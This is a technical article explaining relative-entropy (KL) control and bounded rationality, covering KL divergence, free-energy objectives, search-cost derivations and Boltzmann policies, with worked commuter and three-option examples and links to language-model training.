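# Relative-entropy (KL) control: how penalising divergence from a default distribution limits an agent's policy

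## Policies, default distributions and relative entropy

Relative-entropy control specifies how an agent should act by rewarding good outcomes and penalising behaviour that departs from a default, which may be a habit, a random walk or an earlier version of the same system. The size of the penalty comes from relative entropy, a measure from information theory of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced this measure in 1951, so it is commonly called KL divergence, and the method KL control. Control engineers, economists, psychologists and the people who train language models all use versions of the same formula.

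An agent that only maximises reward has to find the best option, which it can't do when the set of options is large enough. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) proposed penalising the agent for diverging from a default distribution as a remedy. They claimed that this penalty controls the size of the solution space, which is roughly how far the agent must narrow its options before it can act. Whether that is right depends on how "size" and a few other terms are defined.

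### A commuter with a habit

A commuter can drive to work over a bridge or through a tunnel. Out of habit, she takes the bridge on 80% of mornings and the tunnel on 20%. These probabilities are her default distribution, written π0.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In this example, every morning is the same, so a policy is two probabilities that add up to one. If the tunnel flooded in heavy rain, she would need one pair for wet mornings and another for dry ones. An action can also be much larger than a turn of the wheel, such as a whole plan or written answer.

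The reward, r(a), measures how good action a is. Say the tunnel saves ten minutes, so r(tunnel) = 10 and r(bridge) = 0. A perfect maximiser would take the tunnel every morning.

The default is also called the prior, reference policy, base policy or passive dynamics, and these names reflect different interpretations. In control engineering, it is what the system does when nobody steers it. For Ortega and colleagues, it represents the agent's prior knowledge about which choices are good. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026), which models consumers who can process only a limited amount of information, treats an agent that never leaves its default as acting purely out of habit.

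### Relative entropy, term by term

The relative entropy of a policy from the default is

D(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π0(a)]

where the sum runs over all actions. For each action, divide its new probability by its default probability, take the logarithm, and multiply by the new probability. The logarithm is positive for an action that the agent now takes more often, negative for one it takes less often, and zero for one it has left alone. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one bit is about 0.693 nats.

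Suppose the commuter starts splitting her mornings evenly. For the tunnel the ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, its logarithm is 0.916, and half of that is 0.458. For the bridge the ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, its logarithm is −0.470, and half of that is −0.235. The total is 0.223 nats, or 0.322 bits.

The separate terms can be read as payments. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* describes a controller that sets a price for each possible next state before the system moves, then pays the price of whichever state occurs. The price is the logarithm of the ratio, and when it is negative the controller receives money instead. Relative entropy is the controller's expected payment. The commuter pays 0.916 on each tunnel morning and gets back 0.470 on each bridge morning. Weisstein's *Relative Entropy* notes that relative entropy is at least zero, and is zero only when the two distributions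 are the same, so the refunds can never exceed the payments on average.

Relative entropy measures how far behaviour has moved from the default, but not the direction of the move or whether it was a good idea. Taking the tunnel every morning gives log(1/0.2) = 1.609 nats. Taking the bridge every morning gives log(1/0.8) = 0.223 nats, exactly the same as the even split.

Relative entropy is also not symmetric. If the habit had been an even split and the new policy were 80% bridge, the relative entropy would be 0.193 nats rather than 0.223. The order matters because the average is taken over what the agent does now. An action it drops altogether contributes nothing directly, but the probability moved to other actions adds to the relative entropy. The total is therefore small when the agent gives up a rare action and large when it starts taking one regularly.

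### Options the default never takes

The support of a distribution is the set of options to which it gives a probability above zero. Suppose the commuter could also take a ferry, but the default gives it probability zero, so the ferry is outside the default's support. Any policy that gives the ferry a positive probability, even one in a thousand, then has infinite relative entropy from the default, and no finite reward can offset the resulting penalty.

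In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) requires any transition with probability zero under the default to have probability zero under the policy, and he counts this constraint as a benefit. His agents change the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and without the constraint they could make physically impossible jumps straight to the goal. The same restriction applies in language-model training, where the default is usually an earlier version of the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that a response with probability zero under that earlier model stays impossible under the penalty.

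A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for choosing a rare option, provided the option's probability under the default is not zero. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the option's rarity. Choosing with certainty an option that the default takes one time in a million gives a divergence of 13.8 nats, and making that option a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 nats.

### When the default is uniform

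Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures how uncertain one is about what the agent will do. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action, and log N when all N actions are equally likely. If the default is itself uniform, giving each action probability 1/N, then

D(π‖π0) = log N − H(π).

Since log N is constant, penalising the agent for divergence from a uniform default is equivalent to rewarding it for entropy. The commuter's 80/20 habit has an entropy of 0.500 nats, and log 2 is 0.693. The difference, 0.193 nats, is the divergence in the reversed example above.

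Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward, uses this equivalence heavily. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places two well-known algorithms, Soft Q-Learning and Soft Actor-Critic, in this category. I think an entropy bonus still mathematically involves a default.

In *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, Gottwald and Braun (2020) show that the classic argument for maximising entropy already assumes a uniform default, because it counts the ways of dropping many items into equally probable buckets. If the buckets have unequal probabilities, the same argument yields relative entropy. A uniform default also depends on how one lists the options. For example, counting the tunnel's two lanes separately raises the tunnel's share from a half to two thirds.

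### The free-energy objective

The agent's objective combines reward and charge:

F[π] = Σ π(a) r(a) − λ D(π‖π0)

This quantity is the free energy, and the agent picks the policy that makes it as large as possible. The penalty weight λ is the reward the agent gives up per nat of divergence. Its inverse, α = 1/λ, is the inverse temperature, and it measures how strongly reward outweighs the default. For the commuter, λ is in minutes per nat:

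| Policy | Minutes saved on average | Divergence (nats) | Free energy at λ = 10 | Free energy at λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habit (20% tunnel) | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Even split | 5 | 0.223 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Always tunnel | 10 | 1.609 | −6.1 | 6.8 |

At ten minutes per nat, the even split beats both the habit and the switch to the tunnel. At two minutes per nat, switching is the best of the three. Under the best policy overall, which a formula known as the Boltzmann policy gives directly, the agent takes the tunnel on about 40% of mornings at ten minutes per nat and 97% at two. The agent returns to its habit as α goes to zero and becomes a perfect maximiser as α grows without limit.

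Even at 97% she still sometimes takes the slower road. Todorov illustrates this with a coin toss in which heads incurs a loss of 1 and tails incurs none. The agent may bias a fair coin, with a penalty of one unit per nat of divergence. Leaving the coin fair gives an average loss of 0.5, while making it land tails every time gives a total of 0.69. The best choice is to let heads come up 27% of the time, for a total of 0.38. In ordinary expected-utility theory some deterministic choice is always among the best, but here it is better to leave a little probability on the worse option, because the first small amount reduces the divergence a lot and loses hardly any reward.

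The theory does not determine the value of λ. Ortega (2026), in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, states that no value is special and treats relative entropy as one member of a wider family of possible penalties. The 2015 paper also makes a strong assumption, which Ortega and colleagues call central, that the single number α represents every limit on the agent's deliberation, whatever its source.

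The name "free energy" comes from thermodynamics, where it means the part of a system's energy that can do work (total energy minus temperature times entropy). Bhandari notes that only the form of the problem is borrowed and that no literal temperature is involved. Physicists minimise free energy, but the agent here maximises it because reward corresponds to negative energy. Notation also varies between sources. Bhandari writes β for α, whereas *From Approximation to Emergence* writes β for λ, so a large β means a weak penalty in the first and a strong penalty in the second.

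### Looking at every option, or only at some

Ortega and colleagues write plain maximisation as a simple loop over N candidates that evaluates each one, keeps the best so far, and returns the winner. With enough parallel hardware the running time can fall to the order of log N, but the agent still inspects all N candidates, because it can't identify the best one without comparing it with all the others. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that must choose a direction in which to flee. A predator would probably eat the antelope before it had considered every path.

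An agent that maximises free energy can draw candidate policies at random from the default distribution, test each without comparing it with the others, and stop at the first one that passes. The inverse temperature, α, sets how strict the test is. Ortega and colleagues simulated this with a uniform default over a million policies, whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. As α rose, the number of policies the agent inspected rose roughly in proportion, while its utility rose by less and less.

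The search would take the same effort with a billion policies as with a million, provided the mix of good and bad ones stayed the same. If only one of the billion were good, and the default made it no more likely than the others, the agent would have to settle for a poor policy or keep drawing for a very long time.

### Where the idea comes from, and what "size" might mean

The idea that agents settle for "good enough" goes back to Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s. The relative-entropy version is more recent and comes from engineering and physics. Todorov proposed the penalty in 2006, largely because it turns a hard class of control problems into linear equations. Ortega and Braun started from the physics of a molecule in a box, where pushing the molecule into a fraction p of the volume takes work proportional to −log p. They treated a decision in the same way, as a change from prior to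 final behaviour that uses up resources.

Ortega and Braun brought this work together in their 2015 paper with Justin Dyer, Kee-Eung Kim and Naftali Tishby. They also distinguished it from KL control. In Todorov's setting the randomness comes from the environment, whereas in theirs it comes from the agent's limited capacity to process information. The formula is the same, but claims about how hard the agent has to search make sense only under their interpretation.

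That brings back the claim about the size of the solution space. Ortega and colleagues tie it to α: near zero, almost any proposal passes and the problem is easy, and far from zero it is hard. But "size" could refer to several things:

- the number of candidates, N, which the charge does not change;
- the number of draws the agent should expect to make before it accepts one;
- the spread of the final policy over the options, which entropy measures;
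- the range of policies open to the agent under a hard limit on divergence, the budget K.

If the commuter lists the tunnel's two lanes as separate options and divides the tunnel's 20% between them, N rises from two to three, but her search gets no harder. Splitting evenly between the bridge and the tunnel and always taking the bridge both have a relative entropy of 0.223 nats from the default, though the first policy uses both roads and the second uses only one.

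## Why search effort can be measured by relative entropy

An agent that samples options until it finds one that is good enough spends effort inspecting them. To subtract that effort from reward, Ortega and colleagues had to express both in the same units. They model deliberation as a random search, propose three rules for measuring search effort, and derive the free energy from them. The algebra is short and correct, but whether it describes the effort behind a real decision depends on the rules and the kind of search.

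### Drawing until something hits

The agent searches a reference set B, which contains every possibility it might inspect. B excludes possibilities the agent can't reach or already knows are bad. The acceptable possibilities form a target set A within B. The agent draws one possibility at random from B and stops if it belongs to A. Otherwise, it learns nothing from the miss and draws again from the whole of B.

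Each draw succeeds with probability Pr(A|B), the share of B's probability that lies in A, so the expected number of draws is 1/Pr(A|B). Suppose B contains 1,024 equally likely plans, of which 16 are acceptable. The chance of success on each draw is 1/64, so the agent makes 64 draws on average. About half of searches finish within 45 draws, and one in twenty takes more than 190.

Ortega and colleagues then require three things of a cost:

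- It depends only on Pr(A|B), and changes continuously with it.
- It adds up over stages, so that narrowing 1,024 plans to 128 and then to 16 costs the same in total as going straight to 16.
- It is higher when the target is less probable.

Probabilities multiply over stages while costs add, so the cost f of hitting a target of probability p has to satisfy f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Only a logarithm does that, which gives

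C(A|B) = −(1/α) log Pr(A|B)

for some positive number α. They call this the decision complexity. It equals 1/α times the logarithm of the expected number of draws. With α = 1 and base-2 logarithms, narrowing 1,024 plans to 16 costs 6 bits. In nats that is 4.16, so an agent with a penalty weight of two minutes per nat treats the search as costing 8.3 minutes.

Additivity is the most important of the three rules because it excludes the expected number of draws, which satisfies the other two. Narrowing 1,024 plans to 128 takes 8 draws on average, and narrowing 128 to 16 takes another 8, for a total of 16. Going directly from 1,024 to 16 takes 64. In bits, each stage takes 3 and the direct search takes 6. The rules therefore lead to a measure of effort that an agent can't reduce by searching in stages, even though doing so here cuts the number of draws by three quarters.

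### From nested sets to free energy

So far, all acceptable plans have been treated as equally good. But a policy usually has to favour some actions without ruling out the rest. Ortega and colleagues handle this by representing both the default and the policy as sets, one inside the other.

The commuter's default is like a box of 100 tickets, 80 for the bridge and 20 for the tunnel, from which she draws one each morning. The box is the reference set B. To change her behaviour without changing the box, she voids some tickets and draws until she finds a valid one. The valid tickets are the target set A. For an even split between bridge and tunnel, she leaves all 20 tunnel tickets and only 20 bridge tickets valid. With 40 valid tickets out of 100, she needs 2.5 draws on average, so her search effort is log 2.5 = 0.916 nats.

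Write k(a) for the share of action a's tickets that remain valid, which is 1 for the tunnel and 1/4 for the bridge. For every action,

π(a) Pr(A|B) = π0(a) k(a)

because each side is the probability that a single draw produces a valid ticket for a. Taking negative logarithms, averaging over the policy and dividing by α gives

C(A|B) = Σ π(a) [−(1/α) log k(a)] + (1/α) D(π‖π0).

The sum on the right is the average effort of finding a valid ticket for an action when the agent already knows it will take that action. The remaining term is the relative-entropy penalty, which Ortega and colleagues interpret as the extra effort of searching without knowing the final choice in advance. For the commuter, with α = 1, the effort when the choice is known is 1.386 nats for the bridge and zero for the tunnel, for an average of 0.693. Adding the relative entropy of 0.223 gives the total of 0.916.

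The last step defines the utility of an action as a constant minus its choice-specific cost, so an action that keeps more of its tickets has a higher utility. Substituting this definition into the formula and reversing the signs turns the total cost into the free energy. The agent then holds the utilities fixed and looks for the policy with the highest free energy.

The tunnel saves ten minutes, and the two choice-specific costs differ by 1.386 nats, so λ must be 7.2 minutes per nat. At that weight, the even split is the best policy. Its free energy is 3.4 minutes, the ten minutes the tunnel would save minus 6.6 minutes for the whole search.

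The total cost determines the number of draws, and relative entropy is only part of that cost. The commuter's relative entropy of 0.223 nats would by itself correspond to 1.25 draws, half the true figure. Relative entropy equals the total cost when the agent discards some options and keeps the others in their default proportions. In the search for 16 plans among 1,024, for example, every remaining plan keeps all its tickets, so the choice-specific costs are zero and relative entropy accounts for all 6 bits.

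In this model, relative entropy is a lower limit on the logarithm of the expected number of draws, but it can be far below it. With as few void tickets as possible, the expected number of draws is the largest value of π(a)/π0(a) over all actions. Suppose a policy follows the default 99% of the time and otherwise takes a plan that the default picks one time in a million. Its relative entropy is only 0.08 nats, but the agent needs about 10,000 draws on average.

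### An agent that runs out of time

Ortega and colleagues argue that agents can reason about their own reasoning, but that this meta-reasoning can't define bounded rationality. A meta-reasoning agent would subtract the cost C of evaluating each policy from the policy's utility U, then pick the policy with the largest difference. But U − C is just another function to maximise. Maximising it also takes effort, so the agent would have to subtract a further cost for that, and so on without end. Maximising U − C is also typically harder than maximising U.

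One proposal is that the agent tries to maximise utility alone, unexpectedly runs out of resources, and has to act on whatever policy it has reached. The agent works through a series of problems with different penalties, in order of rising cost. The penalty at which the work stops is fixed beforehand but hidden from the agent, so it can't plan around it. To an outside observer, the agent appears to have deliberately traded utility against cost. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, say that this ban on reasoning about costs is what separates the theory from the meta-reasoning approach of the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

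In an example from Ortega and Braun, an agent draws numbered balls from an urn, putting each one back, and after m draws reports the largest number it has seen. The agent follows this fixed rule and never calculates a free energy, but an observer sees random choices that shift towards larger numbers as m grows. If the numbers vary continuously, these choices follow exactly the Boltzmann form, the default times exp(α × reward). Here α is m − 1, and the reward is the logarithm of the share of balls below the chosen number.

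They also prove a version for finite sets, in which the distribution of the largest of α draws gets exponentially closer to a Boltzmann policy as α increases. This result is weaker than it sounds, because both distributions converge on the best option anyway and the bound is loosest when there are few draws, which is when the limits on the agent matter most.

I don't think this completely removes the regress. In a version of the urn example with ten possible numbers, Ortega and Braun set a cost of 0.02 per draw and find a best sample size of 35. They describe the agent as stopping when further draws no longer seem worth the effort. But an agent that knew when to stop would already have reasoned about its own deliberation costs. The consistent reading is that something outside the agent sets the limit, such as a deadline or a designer who chooses α. Gottwald and Braun, in their 2020 article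 on free energy, likewise suggest treating the trade-off as an "as if" description, since a system can make the right choices without knowing its deliberation costs.

### Whether the definition of utility is circular

The derivation defines utility in terms of cost, then describes the agent as trading one against the other. Ortega and colleagues do this deliberately, to reduce choices, probabilities and utilities to a single concept. They justify it with revealed preference, the economist's idea that what people prefer is what they tend to choose. If deliberation makes an agent more likely to take an action, the agent evidently prefers that action. This version needs only a tendency, whereas standard expected-utility theory requires the agent to make the same choice every time.

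But such a definition fits almost any policy, because for any default and any policy that uses the same options, setting r(a) = λ log [π(a)/π0(a)] makes the policy optimal. Observing one change in behaviour therefore can't contradict the theory. Ortega and Lee acknowledge the general point that one can always construct an objective that a given policy maximises.

An engineer who writes down the reward beforehand can ignore this problem, but it is more serious for psychologists and economists, who have to infer utility from behaviour. They can still test the theory by fixing the reward independently, for example in money, and checking whether the same rewards explain people's choices under different time limits.

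Ortega has since proposed a way to measure the information cost from behaviour instead of postulating it. The experimenter runs the same agent repeatedly with its rewards multiplied by various fractions between zero and one, and records what each resulting policy would earn with unscaled rewards. The information cost is what the agent earns when its rewards are unscaled minus the average of these earnings. For the commuter at 7.2 minutes per nat, the unscaled figure is 5 minutes and the average over all scales is 3.4. The difference, 1.6 minutes, is her relative-entropy penalty.

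The method doesn't assume that the cost is relative entropy. In simulations, Ortega applied it to three learners with different built-in costs and recovered the trade-off curve of each. But it does assume that the agent optimally trades reward against some cost of this general kind, so it reduces the circularity without fully removing it.

### When the options have structure

Ortega and colleagues restrict their argument to large, unstructured sets of options. Their example is finding the longest straw in a messy pile, where there is no way to group the straws to save effort. Many real problems have structure that an agent can use to search faster. If the 1,024 plans were in order of price, and the agent wanted a block of 16 around a certain price, it could compare that price with the one at the midpoint, discard half the list, and repeat. This would take six comparisons instead of 64 random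 draws.

*Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) starts from this difference and derives the information cost without assuming any particular search. It defines an elementary computation as a small shift of probability that makes two options less equal. This is the reverse of a transfer studied in the economics of inequality, in which a richer person gives some income to a poorer one. A decision is a sequence of such shifts, and any measure that rises with every shift counts as a cost function. When the default isn't uniform, the paper divides each option into equally likely pieces, with the number of pieces proportional to the option's default probability, much like the commuter's tickets.

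A great many functions qualify, including the Pearson χ² divergence, which is the default's average of (π/π0 − 1)². For the search among 1,024 plans it comes to 63, which is the expected number of draws after the first. Splitting the search changes this figure:

| How the agent gets from 1,024 plans to 16 | Pearson χ² cost | Relative entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In one step | 63 | 6 |
| In two steps, each keeping one eighth | 14 | 6 |
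| In six steps, each keeping half | 6 | 6 |

Gottwald and Braun prove that splitting a decision never raises its cost when the cost is measured by an f-divergence, a broad family that includes the measures in both columns. They also prove that relative entropy, up to a constant factor, is the only cost function that splitting leaves unchanged. They suggest interpreting relative entropy as the minimum processing that any strategy requires, provided that a single choice between two equal halves counts as one unit. They note that it is still an open question which cost functions can be written as a multiple of relative entropy plus a nonnegative remainder.

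This result answers the objection about structured search, but it changes how bits relate to search effort. The number of operations grows exponentially with the number of bits when the options are unstructured, but only in proportion to the number of bits when the options are in a perfectly organised list. Six bits can therefore mean 64 operations or 6, so relative entropy alone doesn't determine how many operations a search takes.

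The role of α depends less on the choice of relative entropy as the measure. Gottwald and Braun show that as the inverse temperature α rises, the Boltzmann policies require more effort according to every one of their cost functions, not just relative entropy.

### Other routes to the same penalty

Ortega and Braun derived the logarithm from the physics of a molecule in a box. They argue that setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions follows the same formula as compressing the molecule, though the work per bit differs. Physics would then determine the logarithmic form but not the work per bit, which is why α remains a free parameter.

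Their postulates for the cost of changing an information state are nearly identical to those in the 2015 paper. The argument here does not need tickets or nested sets. The default and the policy each have a free energy, and relative entropy appears in the difference between the two.

The thermodynamic and nested-set derivations don't provide independent support for relative entropy, since both assume additivity from the start. Gottwald and Braun begin with a weaker requirement, that reducing uncertainty should require some resource, and assume additivity only to single out relative entropy. They also keep utility separate from probability at the outset and link the two only through the optimal policy, which avoids the circularity. I find their approach more convincing for both reasons.

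Anyone who rejects additivity can use a different cost. *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026) uses a family of divergences defined by an index (unrelated to the inverse temperature), which is −1 for relative entropy. Fitting this model to subjects' behaviour gave an index of about 3, far from −1. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) proposes the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between options. Unlike relative entropy, this distance can stay finite when a policy uses an option that the default never takes.

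Some arguments for the penalty don't involve search. Ortega and Lee show that maximising free energy is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary who lowers the payoffs after seeing the policy, but incurs an exponentially rising penalty for doing so. The adversary's best strategy is to make the agent indifferent between its options. Against the commuter's even split, the adversary in effect takes 6.6 minutes from the tunnel and adds 3.4 to the bridge, leaving both worth 3.4. On this reading, she mixes her routes to protect against a bad surprise. That could justify the relative-entropy penalty even if it didn't measure how long she spent thinking.

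### Bits and computing time

None of these derivations shows that relative entropy measures computing time. Ortega and colleagues state that nobody knows the exact relationship between their information costs and the time and memory that computer scientists measure. Gottwald and Braun (2020) explain that this is partly because the cost depends only on the agent's starting and final distributions, not on the process that turns one into the other. The cost can represent one resource at a time, such as processing time, but it doesn't determine how to weigh time, memory and power against each other when all three matter.

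Information can also be a poor guide to which computations are worth doing. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) points out that settling an unlikely tie between options may yield a lot of information but hardly improve the decision.

Some models assume a link between relative entropy and time. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets reaction time equal to a fixed motor delay plus a constant times the relative entropy. It cites William Hick's experiments, in which people's response times rose roughly linearly with the information needed to choose a response. That pattern suits an organised search, where each bit takes about one step. If people inspected options one after another at random, their response times would grow exponentially with the number of bits.

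## The Boltzmann policy and how to sample from it

For any default, reward and positive value of α, exactly one policy has the highest free energy. Its formula is short, but computing the exact probabilities requires summing over every option, the exhaustive search that Ortega and colleagues wanted to avoid. An agent that only needs to act can skip the sum and draw one option from the policy. The number of candidates it must inspect first depends on α and on how rarely the default produces good options.

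### Deriving the policy

Multiply each option's default probability by exp(α × reward), then divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

π*(a) = π0(a) exp(α r(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(a) exp(α r(a))

This is the Boltzmann policy. Physicists call the total, Z, the partition function.

To see why no other policy does better, write the reward as r(a) = λ log exp(α r(a)), which changes nothing because λ = 1/α. Reward and penalty then fit inside one logarithm:

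F[π] = λ Σ π(a) log [π0(a) exp(α r(a)) / π(a)] = λ log Z − λ D(π‖π*)

The agent cannot change λ log Z, which depends only on the default, the rewards and α. It can only change D(π‖π*), the relative entropy of its policy from the Boltzmann policy. This is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, so the Boltzmann policy is best.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses this proof and notes that it also gives the loss from following any other policy, λ D(π‖π*). With λ at ten minutes per nat, the commuter's Boltzmann policy takes the tunnel on 40% of mornings, which gives a free energy of 2.95 minutes. The even split is 0.0185 nats away from this policy and loses 0.19 minutes, while always taking the tunnel is 0.905 nats away and loses 9 minutes.

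*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same policy with calculus. It sets the derivative of the objective to zero, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. At the best policy, r(a) − λ log [π(a)/π0(a)] has the same value for every option. An option with a high reward therefore gains probability until the extra penalty cancels its reward advantage.

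Gottwald and Braun require a given expected reward instead of penalising divergence. Among all policies that meet this requirement, the one with the smallest relative entropy from the default is a Boltzmann policy, with α chosen to give that expected reward.

### Three options worked through

Suppose an agent can choose a poor, fair or good option, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Under its default policy, it chooses the poor option 70% of the time, the fair one 25% and the good one 5%.

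At α = 1, the multipliers exp(α r) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying by the default probabilities gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which add up to Z = 1.75. Dividing by Z gives the policy in the second row:

| α | Poor | Fair | Good | Expected reward | Divergence (nats) | Free energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
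| 3 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.08 |
| Without limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 2 |

The divergence is easiest to compute as α times the expected reward, minus log Z. At α = 1 that is 0.811 − 0.559 = 0.252 nats.

At α = 1 the poor option is still the most likely one. Ortega and colleagues warn against always taking the most likely option, because doing so violates the information constraint that the penalty represents. Always taking the poor option has a free energy of −0.36, compared with −0.39 for the fair one and −1.00 for the good one. All three are worse than following the default, which has a free energy of 0.35.

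The derivation still applies when an agent is restricted to a set of policies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the best policy in any such set is the one with the smallest relative entropy from the Boltzmann policy. If the agent can only use deterministic policies, this rule selects the poor option, because that option has the highest probability under the Boltzmann policy.

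### Options with equal rewards

Dividing the formula for one option by the formula for another cancels Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π0(a)/π0(b)] × exp(α [r(a) − r(b)])

For a given α, the odds between two options depend only on their default odds and the difference in their rewards. Adding the same amount to every reward therefore leaves the policy unchanged. If two options have the same reward, the exponential equals one and they keep their default ratio at every value of α.

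Suppose the poor option is split into two options, each with a reward of 0, whose default probabilities are 0.60 and 0.10. The agent takes them 34.3% and 5.7% of the time at α = 1, and 2.3% and 0.4% of the time at α = 3. The ratio stays at six to one for every α because the policy keeps the default's relative preferences between options with equal reward.

This matters most when several options tie for best. An agent that only maximises reward has no reason to choose one of them over another, so many policies are optimal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* studies the extreme case where every answer is either right or wrong, and shows that with any positive penalty only one policy is optimal. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the agent drops the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their default proportions.

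Ortega and colleagues describe this limit as a uniform distribution over the best options, which is correct only if the default gives those options equal probabilities. If the default takes one of the two best options 4% of the time and the other 1%, the agent in this limit takes the first 80% of the time and the second 20%.

### What the decision is worth

The free energy of the Boltzmann policy is λ log Z. Ortega and colleagues call it the certainty-equivalent because the agent values the whole decision as much as a guaranteed reward of that size. In the example, as α increases from near zero, the free energy rises from 0.35, the default's average reward, to 2, the best reward available.

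The gap between the certainty-equivalent and the best reward depends on how often the default takes the best option. Because Z is at least π0(best) × exp(α r(best)), the gap is at most (1/α) log [1/π0(best)]. In the example, this limit is 3.00/α. At α = 3 the limit is 1.00 and the actual gap is 0.92. If the default took the best option one time in a million, the limit would be 13.8/α.

The formula also works for negative α, but the best policy then minimises the free energy instead of maximising it. At α = −1, the poor option's probability rises to 88% and the certainty-equivalent falls to 0.22. As α goes to minus infinity, the certainty-equivalent approaches the worst reward, 0. Ortega and colleagues use negative values for outcomes that an opponent picks, zero for outcomes left to chance, and positive values for the agent's own choices, so a single formula covers minimising, averaging,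 maximising and the cases in between.

### Soft optimality

Researchers often call the Boltzmann policy "soft-optimal", and *Ground States of Quantum Many Body Lattice Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains why. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the maximum reward to value a decision. In KL control with a uniform default, the value depends instead on the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a smooth function that behaves like the maximum when one reward is much larger than the rest.

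When the default is uniform, the approach is known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, since penalising divergence from a uniform default is equivalent to rewarding entropy. In the example with poor, fair and good options, changing only the default to a uniform one raises the agent's probability of taking the good option at α = 1 from 21% to 67%.

Maximum-entropy methods usually leave out the constant log N that separates entropy from relative entropy. This changes the value but not the policy. In the example, the soft value becomes 2.41, which is more than the best reward of 2, because the agent also earns a bonus for being unpredictable. Subtracting log 3 gives a certainty-equivalent of 1.31.

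*Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) points out that a soft policy with two or more options stays random at every positive temperature. This distinguishes it from temporary exploration during learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017), which introduced soft Q-learning, contrasts maximum-entropy policies with Boltzmann exploration, an older technique that applies the exponential to ordinary values. The two give the same probabilities in a single decision but differ over many steps, because soft values also count the randomness of later choices.

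The policy has an exponential form because the penalty is relative entropy. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) show that other divergences in the same family produce different shapes, some with heavier tails and some that give certain options zero probability. If the penalty in the three-option example were half the Pearson χ² divergence, with λ = 1/3, the best policy would take the fair option 71% of the time, the good one 29%, and the poor one never. Under relative entropy with the same λ, the agent takes the poor option 3% of the time.

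### The policy as a Bayesian posterior

The Boltzmann formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and then rescales. The evidence could be approval from a judge who approves option a with probability exp(α [r(a) − U*]), where U* is the best available reward. At α = 1 the judge approves the good option every time, the fair one 37% of the time and the poor one 14% of the time. The judge approves 23.7% of options drawn from the default. An approved option is therefore the good one with probability 0.05/0.237 = 0.21, the same as in the Boltzmann policy.

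In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) applied the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty to language models. They noted that maximising reward alone would, in theory, make a model produce only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward perfectly captured what people want. With the penalty, the original model is the prior and the reward is the evidence, so the target is a distribution over many texts. They argued that this separates choosing a target distribution from finding a way to approximate it, two problems that people tend to confuse.

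Korbak and colleagues concluded more broadly that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for training language models. The algebra doesn't establish that, because the reinforcement learning and Bayesian descriptions lead to the same policy. The word "evidence" is also used loosely, since nobody has observed anything, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how strongly a reward should count. The designer decides that by choosing α. One extra unit of reward multiplies an option's odds by 2.7 at α = 1 and by 20 at α = 3. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that the Bayesian view gave little guidance on such choices.

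In practice, it lets us use the standard tools of Bayesian statistics. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for an agent's whole course of action and notes that the same argument justifies variational inference, a common method for approximating posteriors. The imaginary judge also leads directly to an algorithm for making decisions.

### Drawing options until one passes

The random search that Ortega and colleagues propose is a version of rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951. The agent draws options from the default distribution and accepts each with probability exp(α [r(a) − U*]). The option it eventually accepts follows the Boltzmann policy exactly, even though the agent never computes Z.

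Each draw passes with probability Z/exp(αU*), so the expected number of draws is exp(αU*)/Z. In the three-option example, that is 4.2 draws at α = 1 and 15.6 at α = 3. As α grows without limit, the number approaches 20, because in the limit the agent accepts only the good option, which the default produces one time in 20.

The agent can also inspect its candidates all at once, but it has to decide beforehand how many to draw. For a 99% chance of at least one acceptance, it needs a batch of 18 at α = 1 and 70 at α = 3.

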